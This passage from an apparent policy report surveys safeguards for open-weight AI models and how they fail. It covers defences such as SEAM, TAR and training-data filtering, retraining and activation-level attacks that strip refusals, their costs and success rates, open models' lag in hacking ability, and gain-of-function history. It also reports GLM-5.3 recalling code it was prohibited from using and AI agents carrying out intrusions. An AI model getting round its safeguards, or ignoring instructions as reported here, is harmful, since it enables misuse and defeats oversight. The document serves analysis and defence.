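The method relies on gradients. A gradient contains one number for each weight, and together these numbers give the direction in which a small change would raise the model's error fastest. Ordinary training moves the weights the opposite way, to reduce error. SEAM calculates one gradient on harmful examples, g_a, and another on harmless examples, g_b, and penalises the model when they point the same way:

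L_sd = cos(g_a, g_b)

The cosine is 1 when two directions match and −1 when they are opposite. If SEAM can push it towards −1, each step that makes the model better at harmful answers makes it worse at everything else. The full objective adds two more penalties:

L(θ) = L_ul(θ) + α · L_up(θ) + β · L_sd(θ)

L_ul is an unlearning penalty that makes harmful answers less likely from the start, so an attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model along the way. L_up keeps the model producing sensible refusals. Without it, the model's general abilities collapsed before any attack. α and β set the balance, and Wang and colleagues used 1 and 0.01.

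In one experiment, Wang and colleagues used SEAM to protect a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model, preparing it with half of the categories in a set of harmful questions and then attacking it with the other half. The strongest attack gave an unprotected model a harmfulness score of 77.5 percent and left its general abilities almost intact. The SEAM model scored zero for harmfulness after the same attack, but its average on general tests fell from 50.9 to 26.6 percent, close to guessing on some of them. Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if it scores above 10 percent for harmfulness and above 30 percent on general tests. By that standard the weakest attack compromised the SEAM model, which scored 11.7 percent for harmfulness and 49.7 percent on general tests. SEAM still helped, since an unprotected model scored 27.1 percent for harmfulness after that attack.

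Preparing the model lowered its scores on the general tests by less than one point, and further training on sensitive but harmless questions didn't trigger the collapse, which matters for honest users. But the collapse is only a small setback for an attacker. Wang and colleagues found a ruined copy extremely hard to restore, but the attacker can go back to the file they downloaded and try something else. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that they hadn't tested SEAM on very large models, and that someone might design an attack to avoid the collapse.

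### What outside testers found

Qi and colleagues re-examined two defences, TAR and the earlier RepNoise, which pushes a model's activations on harmful questions towards random noise. They tested the protected models that the defences' developers had published, mostly using attacks that the developers had claimed the defences could withstand.

A repeat of the original RepNoise test used the same code, settings and data, and added only random variation in the attack. Across five runs, that was enough for the defence to fail. Random variation could defeat TAR as well. Small changes to the training software or to the wording of the test questions also made a large difference. *Representation Noising*, the paper that introduced RepNoise, had reported in an appendix that the defence held for three passes through the attacker's data with one random starting number, but failed in a single pass with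 another.

A defence that fails only some of the time is weak protection for a published model, because the attacker can keep trying in private. If each attempt has a 20 percent chance of success, ten independent attempts have an 89 percent chance of at least one success. The attacker needs only one success and can then share the result.

According to Qi and colleagues, the TAR paper claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of retraining. A later version, which cites their criticism, claims resistance to hundreds of steps. In that version, Tamirisa and colleagues also report that TAR's resistance varies against forms of retraining that take less compute and against some settings not used in its training. They expect that later work could fix this, and they show that they could patch particular weaknesses.

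The gap between developers' claims and outside results extends beyond TAR. *TamperBench* (2026), which introduces a shared set of attacks and measurements, cites a finding that defence papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers put the best at several hundred. Current defences of this type also largely failed against *TamperBench*'s own attacks. The gap exists partly because each research group chose its own attacks and its own definition of success, so a defence could look strong if the group hadn't tested the attacks that would have beaten it.

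Qi and colleagues also warn that tests of hazardous knowledge can mislead. Methods meant to erase information often leave it easy to recover, and a model's score on the standard multiple-choice questions sometimes doesn't reflect whether it has lost the knowledge. They don't conclude that durable safeguards are impossible, and they say the existing ones may still make attacks harder for some attackers. But a developer deciding whether to publish a dangerous model needs to know how well the safeguard withstands a determined attacker, which can't be inferred from an average increase in difficulty.

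### Attacks that involve no retraining

TAR, RepNoise and SEAM all assume that the attacker will retrain the model, but the refusal-direction finding had shown that this isn't necessary. Kuo, Smith and Yadav reported in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026) that activation-level attacks still weakened defences built against retraining, raising success rates from below 10 percent in nearly every case to between 16 and 96 percent. These figures are based on the best of many attempts, so a single attempt would usually do worse.

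TAR held up better than SEAM but reduced the model's general knowledge score much more. On a standard test, Kuo and colleagues' unprotected Llama 3.1 model scored 68.0 percent, the SEAM version 63.0 and the TAR version 47.4. They had trained the protected versions themselves, on different data than Wang and colleagues used, which may be why SEAM lowered the score more here than in its developers' tests. A loss of 20 points would put an open model well behind its competitors, and honest users would have good reason to download an unprotected one instead.

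Their partial remedy, ART, borrows TAR's idea of simulating an attack during training, but it simulates an activation-level attack. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against versions of the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 model.

| Protection | Success of retraining | Success of an activation-level attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 77% | 99% |
| TAR | 50% | 83% |
| ART | 77% | 65% |
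| TAR and ART together | 43% | 67% |

ART alone gave no protection against retraining, and TAR alone gave little against the activation-level attack. Combining them gave the best overall protection, but an attacker using the easier of the two attacks still got answers to two thirds of the harmful requests. ART can also make a model refuse harmless requests. In a small Gemma model, it raised the rate of these refusals from zero to 11 percent.

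Adding more simulated attacks to the training would probably help a little each time, but the developer has to anticipate every method an attacker might use over the life of the weights, while attackers can study the finished defence for as long as they like. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to retraining is an incomplete test, because people who run a model themselves may not need to change its weights at all. Kuo and colleagues expect simple attacks to reach harmful knowledge as long as it stays in the model, so they conclude that truly robust safety will need defences that eliminate it.

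### Leaving the dangerous text out

The surest way to keep knowledge out of a model is to leave it out of the training data, because an activation-level attack adds no knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested how much protection this gives by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. Each model was trained on 550 billion tokens, but for some models the researchers first filtered out text about biology relevant to weapons.

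The researchers built the filter in two stages to limit the computing it needed. First, they used a language model to list specialist terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Software searched the training data for those terms and kept any document with fewer than two of them, which was more than 90 percent of the collection. In the second stage, a small AI model read the remaining documents and judged which to remove. The whole process took less than one percent of the computing needed for training. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the word search had flagged, between 8 and 10 percent of the total, although many of these must have been harmless.

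Always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the standard multiple-choice test, so a model can do fairly well without knowing any biology. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never sees the options together and has to judge how likely each answer is separately. On this harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filter caused no noticeable loss on unrelated subjects.

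The researchers then attacked the filtered models by retraining them on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. After about 10,000 steps, the models still showed substantial resistance. The best safeguards applied after training failed more than ten times sooner. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles also broke those safeguards, so an honest user might remove them by accident, but it didn't break the filtered models' resistance.

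However, an attack on the filtered models' activations raised their scores on the multiple-choice test, though not on the harder version. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack improved the models' test-taking skills rather than their knowledge of biology.

Filtering a paper out of the training data doesn't stop a model from using it when a user pastes it into the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one. Adding a second defence, which disrupts the model's internal processing of hazardous text, largely fixed this weakness, but nothing the researchers tried withstood retraining combined with supplied text.

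How much the gap matters depends on who is asking. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right document could read it without the model. This is true of an expert. A novice who has found a difficult paper might get a good deal of help from a model that can explain it, and an AI agent with a search tool could look for the paper too. (For a closed model, the same gap can be useful, since the developer could let trusted users consult a library of hazardous material and keep everyone else out.)

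O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology to make the truth harder to learn. It didn't work, and the false documents often improved the models' scores, perhaps by making the models more familiar with the subject in general.

### What it costs to put the knowledge back

The attack's ten thousand steps took about 17 hours on two data-centre processors, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per processor-hour. The attack used 305 million tokens, about 1/1,800 of the 550 billion the model was trained on.

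The same price gives a rough cost for the attacks that the other defences were tested against. The costs for TAR and SEAM in the table are upper estimates that assume long training examples and, for TAR, 64 examples per step.

| Safeguard | Typical retraining in its developers' tests | Computing cost of one attack | General ability lost, by the developers' own tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAR, for hazardous knowledge | 500 steps | About $25 | 10.6 points |
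| SEAM | 250 steps, 1,000 examples | Under $1 | Less than 1 point |
| Data filtering | About 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens | About $100 | None noticeable |

None of these sums would deter an attacker. The cost grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, but the same attack on a model with 70 billion weights would still cost only about $1,000. The experiments don't show how much more an attacker would have to spend to overcome the filtering. One crude estimate is the cost of training the model on everything the filter removed. If the rejected documents were of average length, the strict filter removed about 47 billion tokens, roughly 150 times as many as the attackers used. Training the 6.9-billion-weight model on all of them would take about 5,200 processor-hours, or $16,000. That is far more than $5, but OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss assumed an attacker with at least $1 million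 to spend.

An activation-level attack can remove refusals without any hazardous material. Restoring filtered knowledge is harder because the attacker needs the right text and the judgement to use it. They must find the relevant papers, leave out the wrong ones, and recognise whether the retrained model's answers are correct. O'Brien and colleagues gave their simulated attackers a great deal of help by letting them use the same specialist collection that the filter's list of terms came from. A real novice would have to assemble such a collection, and an expert who could do so would need the model less.

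The hobbyists who strip refusals from dozens of models have shown that they can run a simple tool, but nothing suggests that they could assemble a collection of specialist texts on dangerous biology, or would want to. A dangerous copy of a filtered model would therefore probably take much longer to appear than one of an ordinary model. But if one capable team rebuilt the knowledge and published the result, the protection would end for everybody.

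### How far the evidence on filtering goes

O'Brien and colleagues trained small models, which they say were not meant to compete with the best models of the same size. They stopped training once the unfiltered model got half of the standard biology questions right, and they didn't turn the models into chat assistants. A filtered model with a hundred times as many weights might work out missing facts from the ordinary biology that the filter let through, or it might need fewer examples to relearn them. We can't tell from these experiments whether either would happen. Earlier filtering experiments were even smaller, though, and one used models with at most 500 million weights and stopped the attack after 500 steps.

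Several developers of much larger models have said that they filter their training data. O'Brien and colleagues complained in 2025 that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked that the filter worked. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss, for example, didn't include retraining on the documents that the company had filtered out. Outsiders would want to see that test because it measures how much protection the filter adds once the model's refusals are gone.

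Tse and colleagues cite several recent studies in favour of filtering, but they note that researchers don't yet know which texts produce which abilities. Without that knowledge, a developer has to either filter too much and lose useful science or miss something important.

Another drawback of filtering is that a developer has to choose the filter before training starts, whereas it can add refusals, TAR or SEAM in a final stage of training. If tests at the end reveal a dangerous ability, removing the cause means training the model again, which would take another 2.1 million processor-hours for the larger gpt-oss model. Tse and colleagues mention newer experiments that confine selected abilities to separate modules during training, so that the developer could leave those modules out of the public release without retraining. So far researchers have shown this only at small scale.

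### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

Filtering training data works well when three conditions hold: the dangerous knowledge is in a recognisable set of documents, few ordinary tasks depend on it, and a model can't easily work it out from what else it has learned. Dangerous biology comes fairly close to meeting all three. Its literature uses specialist words that a simple search can find, and a model can help with homework, medicine in general or office work without knowing how researchers have altered particular viruses. Some scientists, such as vaccine researchers, read the same papers and would lose out, but they could use a filtered model with their own documents in the prompt.

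Hacking fails on all three. To find a flaw in a program, a person has to read code closely and notice where it does something its author didn't intend, which is also how programmers fix bugs. An attack on that flaw is a short program. A developer could remove hacking manuals and collections of past attacks from the training data, which might take away some shortcuts, but a model trained on billions of lines of ordinary code would keep most of the skill. If the developer removed the ordinary code too, few people would want the model.

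TAR's cybersecurity version lost less general knowledge than its biology version, which seems to contradict this, but those experiments used multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity. A model that can't recall the name of an attack can still find a flaw in a program it is given. The general knowledge test covered subjects such as law and history, so it would have detected little of any damage to the model's programming ability.

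Refusals also do little to prevent hacking, as OpenAI's tests of the unmodified gpt-oss showed. General weaknesses limited the model's hacking in those tests, but developers are working hard to remove them because they also hold models back in ordinary work.

Filtering the training data could restore part of the case for releasing weights in biology, where the benefits to defenders do little to justify release. A developer that filtered its data carefully, then tried seriously to restore the missing knowledge and failed, would have much better grounds for publishing than one that cited the model's refusals. No safeguard in the weights offers anything similar for hacking, so the case for publishing a capable model still depends on what defenders can do with it and how much it adds to what attackers already have.

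## How capable open models are and what has followed their release

How much harm a model could do without its refusals depends partly on how far open models trail the best closed ones. Several groups measured this gap in 2026, usually as a lag, which is the time between an open model and the earliest closed model that did as well on the same tests.

### How many months behind

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) puts open models four to seven months behind the frontier, based on two models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. AISI had previously measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

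AISI gave them 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a technically minded beginner could manage to ones for someone with ten years' experience in security. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than another Anthropic model that was seven months older and wasn't among the best at hacking even when it was new. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has only a few such networks and because a model can get stuck through bad planning as well as lack of hacking skill.

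The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or its successor Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government, got a similar result for hacking. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model level with Opus 4.6, released four months before it. In general ability, CAISI judged it level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months before it.

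The research group Epoch AI found the opposite pattern. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the average lag in general ability since January at four months. In October, *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) reported a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the best open model at hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture.

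Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, reported one of the shortest lags. On 3 December, the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a general score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

### Why the figures differ

CAISI and Epoch AI disagree about whether open models are further behind in hacking or in general, probably in part because they use different tests. Z.ai rated GLM-5.2's programming ability between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. On a test that CAISI wrote and the model couldn't have seen in training, GLM-5.2 did much worse than the older Opus 4.6. A developer can tune a model to well-known tests, or the answers may be in its training data, so a lag measured on public tests may be shorter than the real one. GLM-5.2 also scored far below Opus 4.8 on hacking in CAISI's results,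 which contradicts, at least for hacking, press reports from June that it had caught up on long tasks.

The lag also depends on the date it is measured, because it grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by December. A figure taken on release day will therefore nearly always be smaller than an average over the year.

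Evaluators also have to decide which closed models to count. Raschka includes only those the public can use, and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. This choice matters a lot for hacking, because Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, only to selected organisations. Leaving out such a model can make the lag look shorter.

Even an accurate estimate of the lag doesn't show how much better the best closed models are today. In June, GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a general index, which a closed model had reached only 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then scored 60 (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*). AISI similarly warns that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had just made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen, and that nobody could tell from the earlier lag how long open models would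 take to match them.

### Kimi K3 falls short

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. By Raschka's count, the model was 95 days behind the frontier in general ability when its weights were released. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the results of joint tests of its hacking ability by British and American government testers.

They used ExploitBench, a public test built on 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code in web pages. The model receives a known flaw and has to build an exploit, a program that takes advantage of the flaw. The score is the share of milestones it reaches, from crashing the browser to running arbitrary code on the target. Kimi K3 didn't reach that last and most serious milestone for any of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models reached it for 20 on average.

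On AISI's simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, which the testers took as evidence that it can break into small, weakly defended networks if someone directs it and gives it initial access. The simulated network has no defenders, sets off no alarms, and was deliberately built with a way through. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attack.

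A model three months behind overall was therefore far from the best at building exploits, but about five weeks after Moonshot published the weights, another open model was near the best.

### GLM-5.3 catches up

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, about two weeks before it published the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company trained the model specifically to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. The model has 320 billion weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and its licence permits almost any use.

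The table gives ExploitBench scores for the models discussed here, rounded to whole numbers.

| Model | Who could use it | Score | Who reported the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Anyone, from June 2026 | 21% to 24% | US and UK governments |
| Kimi K3 | Anyone, from July 2026 | 32% | US and UK governments |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Customers, with safeguards | 38% | US government |
| GPT-5.5 | Customers, with safeguards | 41% | US government |
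| GLM-5.3 | Anyone, from about the end of August 2026 | 54% | Z.ai |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected organisations, from April 2026 | 57% | US government |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Vetted organisations | 78% | Z.ai |

The testers may have set up the test differently, so a difference of a few points means little. Z.ai's figures for its own model and for Mythos 5 come from Baptista and Chen's Reuters report on the announcement. They also describe a timed test in which GLM-5.3 completed 105 attack-building tasks in two hours and 130 in six. Mythos 5 completed 181 and 247, so GLM-5.3 gained less from the extra four hours. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5. High scores help Z.ai attract customers, but it also published unfavourable comparisons.

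CAISI ran its own tests of GLM-5.3 and on 17 September called it the most capable open model for hacking so far. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), published twelve days later, cites that finding and reports Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic's researchers had GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview try to build complete, working exploits. According to Crónica Viva's *IA* (2026), a Peruvian news report on the tests, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12 percent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14 percent). Chance could easily produce a difference that small. GLM-5.3 took full control of how the target program ran in 4 percent of tests, and Mythos Preview in 6 percent.

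Within five months, an open model had roughly matched a model that Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release. By then, Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 was well ahead of both.

Fasano and colleagues also tested whether simple methods could get past GLM-5.3's safeguards. The model often refused plainly harmful requests, but two methods that left its weights unchanged succeeded 64 and 92 percent of the time, and a copy with its refusals removed complied every time. None of the methods worked on Claude models with their usual protections.

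Anthropic chose and ran these tests, and it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3. The blogger jyn points out this financial motive in *a year to fix security* but thinks the company is right anyway. Outside evidence, including CAISI's assessment, mostly supports the company. The security-testing company Irregular also tested the official version of GLM-5.3 on 13 attack scenarios drawn from real incidents. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that the model refused nothing and completed three scenarios at least once each, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. CAISI has no product to sell, but its assessments compare American models with Chinese ones while the two governments are rivals in AI.

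A high score for finding flaws in familiar software may exaggerate what a model would find in a company's private code. When Irregular hid flaws in well-known open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them, the model often recalled the original code. This recall contributed to about 80 percent of the successful runs that the researchers examined, sometimes by giving the model an early clue and sometimes only by confirming what it had already found. The model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when the researchers prohibited it from doing so. Closed models also recall code this way, so this doesn't necessarily change the ranking.

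### How much removing refusals adds

The activation-level attack adds little to GLM-5.3's usefulness for hacking. Irregular did not need a modified copy, and Anthropic's researchers got past the unmodified model's refusals 92 percent of the time.

The same was true of GLM-5.2. CAISI gave it 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, and it refused most of them, even when the testers used well-known tricks to get round its refusals. It refused none of the ten exploit-building tasks that CAISI gave it with no stated purpose. The refusals seem to depend on whether the user states a malicious purpose. A careful attacker wouldn't state one, so their request would look the same as one from a security professional doing honest work.

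A modified copy still saves some trouble, since its user doesn't need to word requests carefully or retry after a refusal. But most of the danger comes from the model's ability and the loss of the developer's outer protections. Government testers switched those protections off in the closed models before measuring their hacking ability, which an ordinary criminal can't do. A criminal may find the monitored public version of a closed model less useful than an open model that scores lower, and a lag of several months understates what the open release adds.

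### Black October

Nathan Lambert, who writes a newsletter about AI and favours open models, thought the alarm about GLM-5.3 was overdone. On 6 October, more than a month after Z.ai had published the weights, Lambert wrote that the model had crossed the threshold that made Mythos Preview so worrying, but that there was little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert also argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview in April. Lambert thought this would have led to more security incidents by accelerating an existing trend, but expected warnings of unprecedented damage to prove wrong.

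Over the next few weeks, researchers and companies disclosed so many critical flaws in widely used software, including the programming language PHP and the code-management system GitLab, that people began to talk about "Black October". At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals because hackers were thought to have stolen billions.

Lambert (2026) returned to the claim on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. Lambert still largely stands by it but is "nervous about it", and no longer thinks "fine" is the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry handles software. In April, the podcaster Rob Wiblin had said that Mythos Preview in criminal hands would be an actual disaster, and Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted chaos. Lambert still considers Wiblin's claim exaggerated but now calls Mowshowitz's prediction more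 reasonable, although so far the chaos has mostly affected people who run large digital products.

Neither post is strong evidence. The October 6 claim came too soon after the release to show much, and Lambert concedes that it should have defined "fine". The second thoughts followed a wave of disclosures, but a disclosure only means that someone found and reported a flaw. Some of the increase in disclosures came from defenders using closed models. Fasano and colleagues say that the organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Lambert doesn't attribute the PHP, GitLab or Binance incidents to an open model, and notes that cryptocurrency has a long history of thefts, which makes it a poor indicator of anything new.

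### Between a fix and an update

A disclosure can still help attackers, because fixes often take time to reach everyone. Firefox is open source, so outsiders can read a repair to its code before users get the update. An attacker can work out the flaw from the repair and attack people still running the old version. This used to require rare expertise, and most attackers couldn't do it in time.

In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) used GLM-5.3, an open model, to turn fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped into working exploits. They did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Lambert describes one result as a web page that could copy files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it.

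Closed models had this ability first. Mythos Preview had built 8 working exploits on its own from 18 recent Firefox fixes, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*. The Epoch AI result matters more for the argument about release because anyone can download GLM-5.3 and no company can monitor their use of it.

It also shows that attackers save mainly on skill. An attack that once needed a specialist now needs $1,000 and someone who can set up the model. Removing refusals from GLM-5.3 costs about $1,200, little more than the price of a single exploit, and the attacker may not need to remove them.

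Lambert points out that an attacker with an exploit would still have to get people to visit the page, and then find a way to profit from what it collected. Developers can also keep fixes private until the update is ready, or ship updates sooner. These measures may not be enough, because AI agents can sometimes find a flaw with very little information. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose agents found one from only a rough idea of what it was about, well before the public fix.

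### Attacks where the model is known

AI has already carried out large parts of real cyberattacks. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) gives three examples, though its publisher, Booz Allen Hamilton, is a consultancy that works on cyber defence and attack and has an interest in making the threat look urgent. In late 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that AI had conducted almost entirely by itself. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. By mid-August, suspected Chinese actors had reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country.

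The espionage campaign, which used Claude, and the Hugging Face intrusion both involved closed models. Booz Allen Hamilton doesn't name a model in its summary of the third case. None of these accounts connects a serious cyberattack to an open model, let alone one with its refusals removed. Such attacks may still have happened. Investigators may know of cases they haven't made public, or may not know what the attackers used.

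Fake sexual images made with open image models, by contrast, already had real victims when Kapoor and colleagues wrote in 2024. The victims often find out because the images circulate. This harm didn't depend on anyone switching off a chat model's refusals.

Criminals would have good reasons to prefer an open model for hacking. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe describes a criminal economy in which different groups sell stolen access, move money and trade in tools. Saxe expects that privately run agents could help in many parts of this economy, for example by letting one person supervise several break-ins at once. This is a forecast of what a model at GLM-5.2's level could change, and it doesn't show how many criminals have changed their methods.

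### Biology

Far less is known about open models' abilities in dangerous biology, and those abilities can't be inferred from a result in hacking. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its tests, and Z.ai's extra training for GLM-5.3 was in security.

CAISI asked GLM-5.2 a set of sensitive biological questions. The model answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than other Chinese models. Well-known jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI measured only whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct. CAISI tested only the original model, and says its results are a lower limit on how easily someone could misuse an open model.

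The safety organisation SaferAI found GLM-5.2's abilities in biology and hacking only a few months behind those of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The model refused none of SaferAI's biology tasks, all of which could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. CAISI found that the model refused some sensitive questions, and the difference may come from the wording, as it did for hacking.

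General science scores also suggest a fairly small gap. CAISI measured 91 percent for GLM-5.2 and 93 percent for Mythos Preview on graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, and 75 and 83 percent on harder problems in the same sciences. These gaps are much smaller than the one in building exploits, where Mythos Preview scored more than twice as high. But both models scored near the top of the first test, which leaves little room for a difference to show, and neither test covers weapons.

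A tester can run a hacking exploit to see whether it works, but nobody can safely test instructions for making a pathogen that way. Testers instead have to judge written answers, usually without knowing what a person could do with them in a laboratory. There is therefore good evidence that open models answer sensitive biological questions, and some evidence that they know nearly as much as closed models, but it is unclear how much they would help someone trying to make a weapon.

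### What a lack of known cases is worth

Suppose it seems equally likely at first that people have used open models in five serious attacks or in none. If investigators can identify the model in one attack out of ten, they have a 59 percent chance (0.9^5) of missing all five, so finding no cases should lower the probability of the five attacks from 50 percent to 37 percent. If investigators can identify the model half the time, finding no cases should lower it to 3 percent.

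The true rate is probably much closer to the lower figure, since a company can see and report misuse of its closed model but not of a downloaded one. After a break-in, the victim may find the attacker's tools but no evidence of which model the attacker used. Closed models would therefore make up most of the known cases even if criminals used open ones just as often.

The lack of known cases also covers only the three months or so since GLM-5.3's weights were released, and an intrusion can go unnoticed for longer than that. Earlier open models were much worse at building exploits, so their record is little help in predicting what will happen with this one. A biological attack requires materials and laboratory work, so even a substantial increase in risk might produce no attack for years.

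None of this is a reason to assume that hidden attacks are common. There is no way to show that criminals use an open model widely if nobody can see who uses it. Treating every missing case as a well-hidden one also makes it impossible to test the claim that such attacks are common.

Total losses from cyberattacks would be more informative, since victims often notice a theft or a shutdown whatever tool caused it. If losses stayed flat while defences stayed the same, the harm from open models couldn't be large. If losses rose, we still wouldn't know which models were responsible, because closed models have improved over the same months. The attacker's computer is one of the few things that could show which model was used in an individual attack, if the police seize it and the model is still there.

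## What the disputes over gain-of-function papers teach

Virologists have argued since 2011 about whether to publish some gain-of-function research, in which scientists give an organism a new or stronger property, such as easier transmission. The research could help prevent a pandemic but might also help someone cause one. The argument started with H5N1, a bird flu that had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it but rarely passed from one person to another. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus University Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people.

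### The H5N1 papers

By the autumn of 2011, Fouchier had submitted a paper to *Science* and Kawaoka one to *Nature*. The US government, which had helped pay for both studies, asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review them. In December the board advised the journals to publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and any other details that would let someone repeat the work. The board had never given such advice before, and the journals were free to ignore it.

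In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would stop this kind of experiment for 60 days, but the moratorium lasted a year. In February the World Health Organization brought together a small group, also including both men, that favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay. The board met again at the end of March to consider revised versions, and voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Both papers came out in full, in May and June.

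Since December, the revised papers had made it clearer that the new viruses were less deadly to ferrets than early reports had suggested. The board had also heard more evidence that the results would help people who track flu outbreaks, and the government had just adopted a policy for reviewing such research. Nobody had found a practical way to send the missing details only to the scientists who needed them.

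Supporters of full publication argued that laboratories watching for new flu strains needed to know which mutations to look for, and that vaccine makers could start work earlier. The studies had also shown that H5N1 could become able to spread through the air among mammals, which some experts had doubted. Opponents feared that a hostile group or a careless laboratory would repeat the work. They also doubted the benefits, because knowing which mutations to look for helps only where someone regularly tests birds and can act on the results.

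It was unclear who had the right to decide. The board advised the American government, but one of the papers came from the Netherlands, and the countries with the most human cases were Indonesia, Egypt and Vietnam. The Dutch government treated Fouchier's paper as an export and made him apply for a licence, which it granted in April 2012.

The question also came up very late. The funders had approved the work years earlier, both viruses existed, and Fouchier had already described his results at a conference. The board could only recommend what to cut from a finished paper. It couldn't prevent an accident with the viruses or undo earlier disclosures of the details.

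### From papers to funding

American officials later tried, for the most part, to ask the question sooner. In 2014, government laboratories had a series of accidents, including one that may have exposed staff to live anthrax and another in which a laboratory shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and other scientists called for a halt to work on potential pandemic viruses until someone had measured the risks. A rival group, which included Kawaoka, replied that laboratories could do the work safely. That October, the government paused funding for experiments likely to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to transmit. The pause affected 18 projects, seven of which soon received exemptions.

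The pause ended in December 2017, when the US health department adopted a framework for weighing the risks and benefits of such experiments before funding them. In May 2024 the government announced a broader policy that gave universities and other research institutions more responsibility for identifying dangerous projects. On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy took effect, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a replacement policy. The National Institutes of Health carried out the order through two notices, from May and June 2025, which are listed in its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). The suspension stopped 40 projects, about half related to tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

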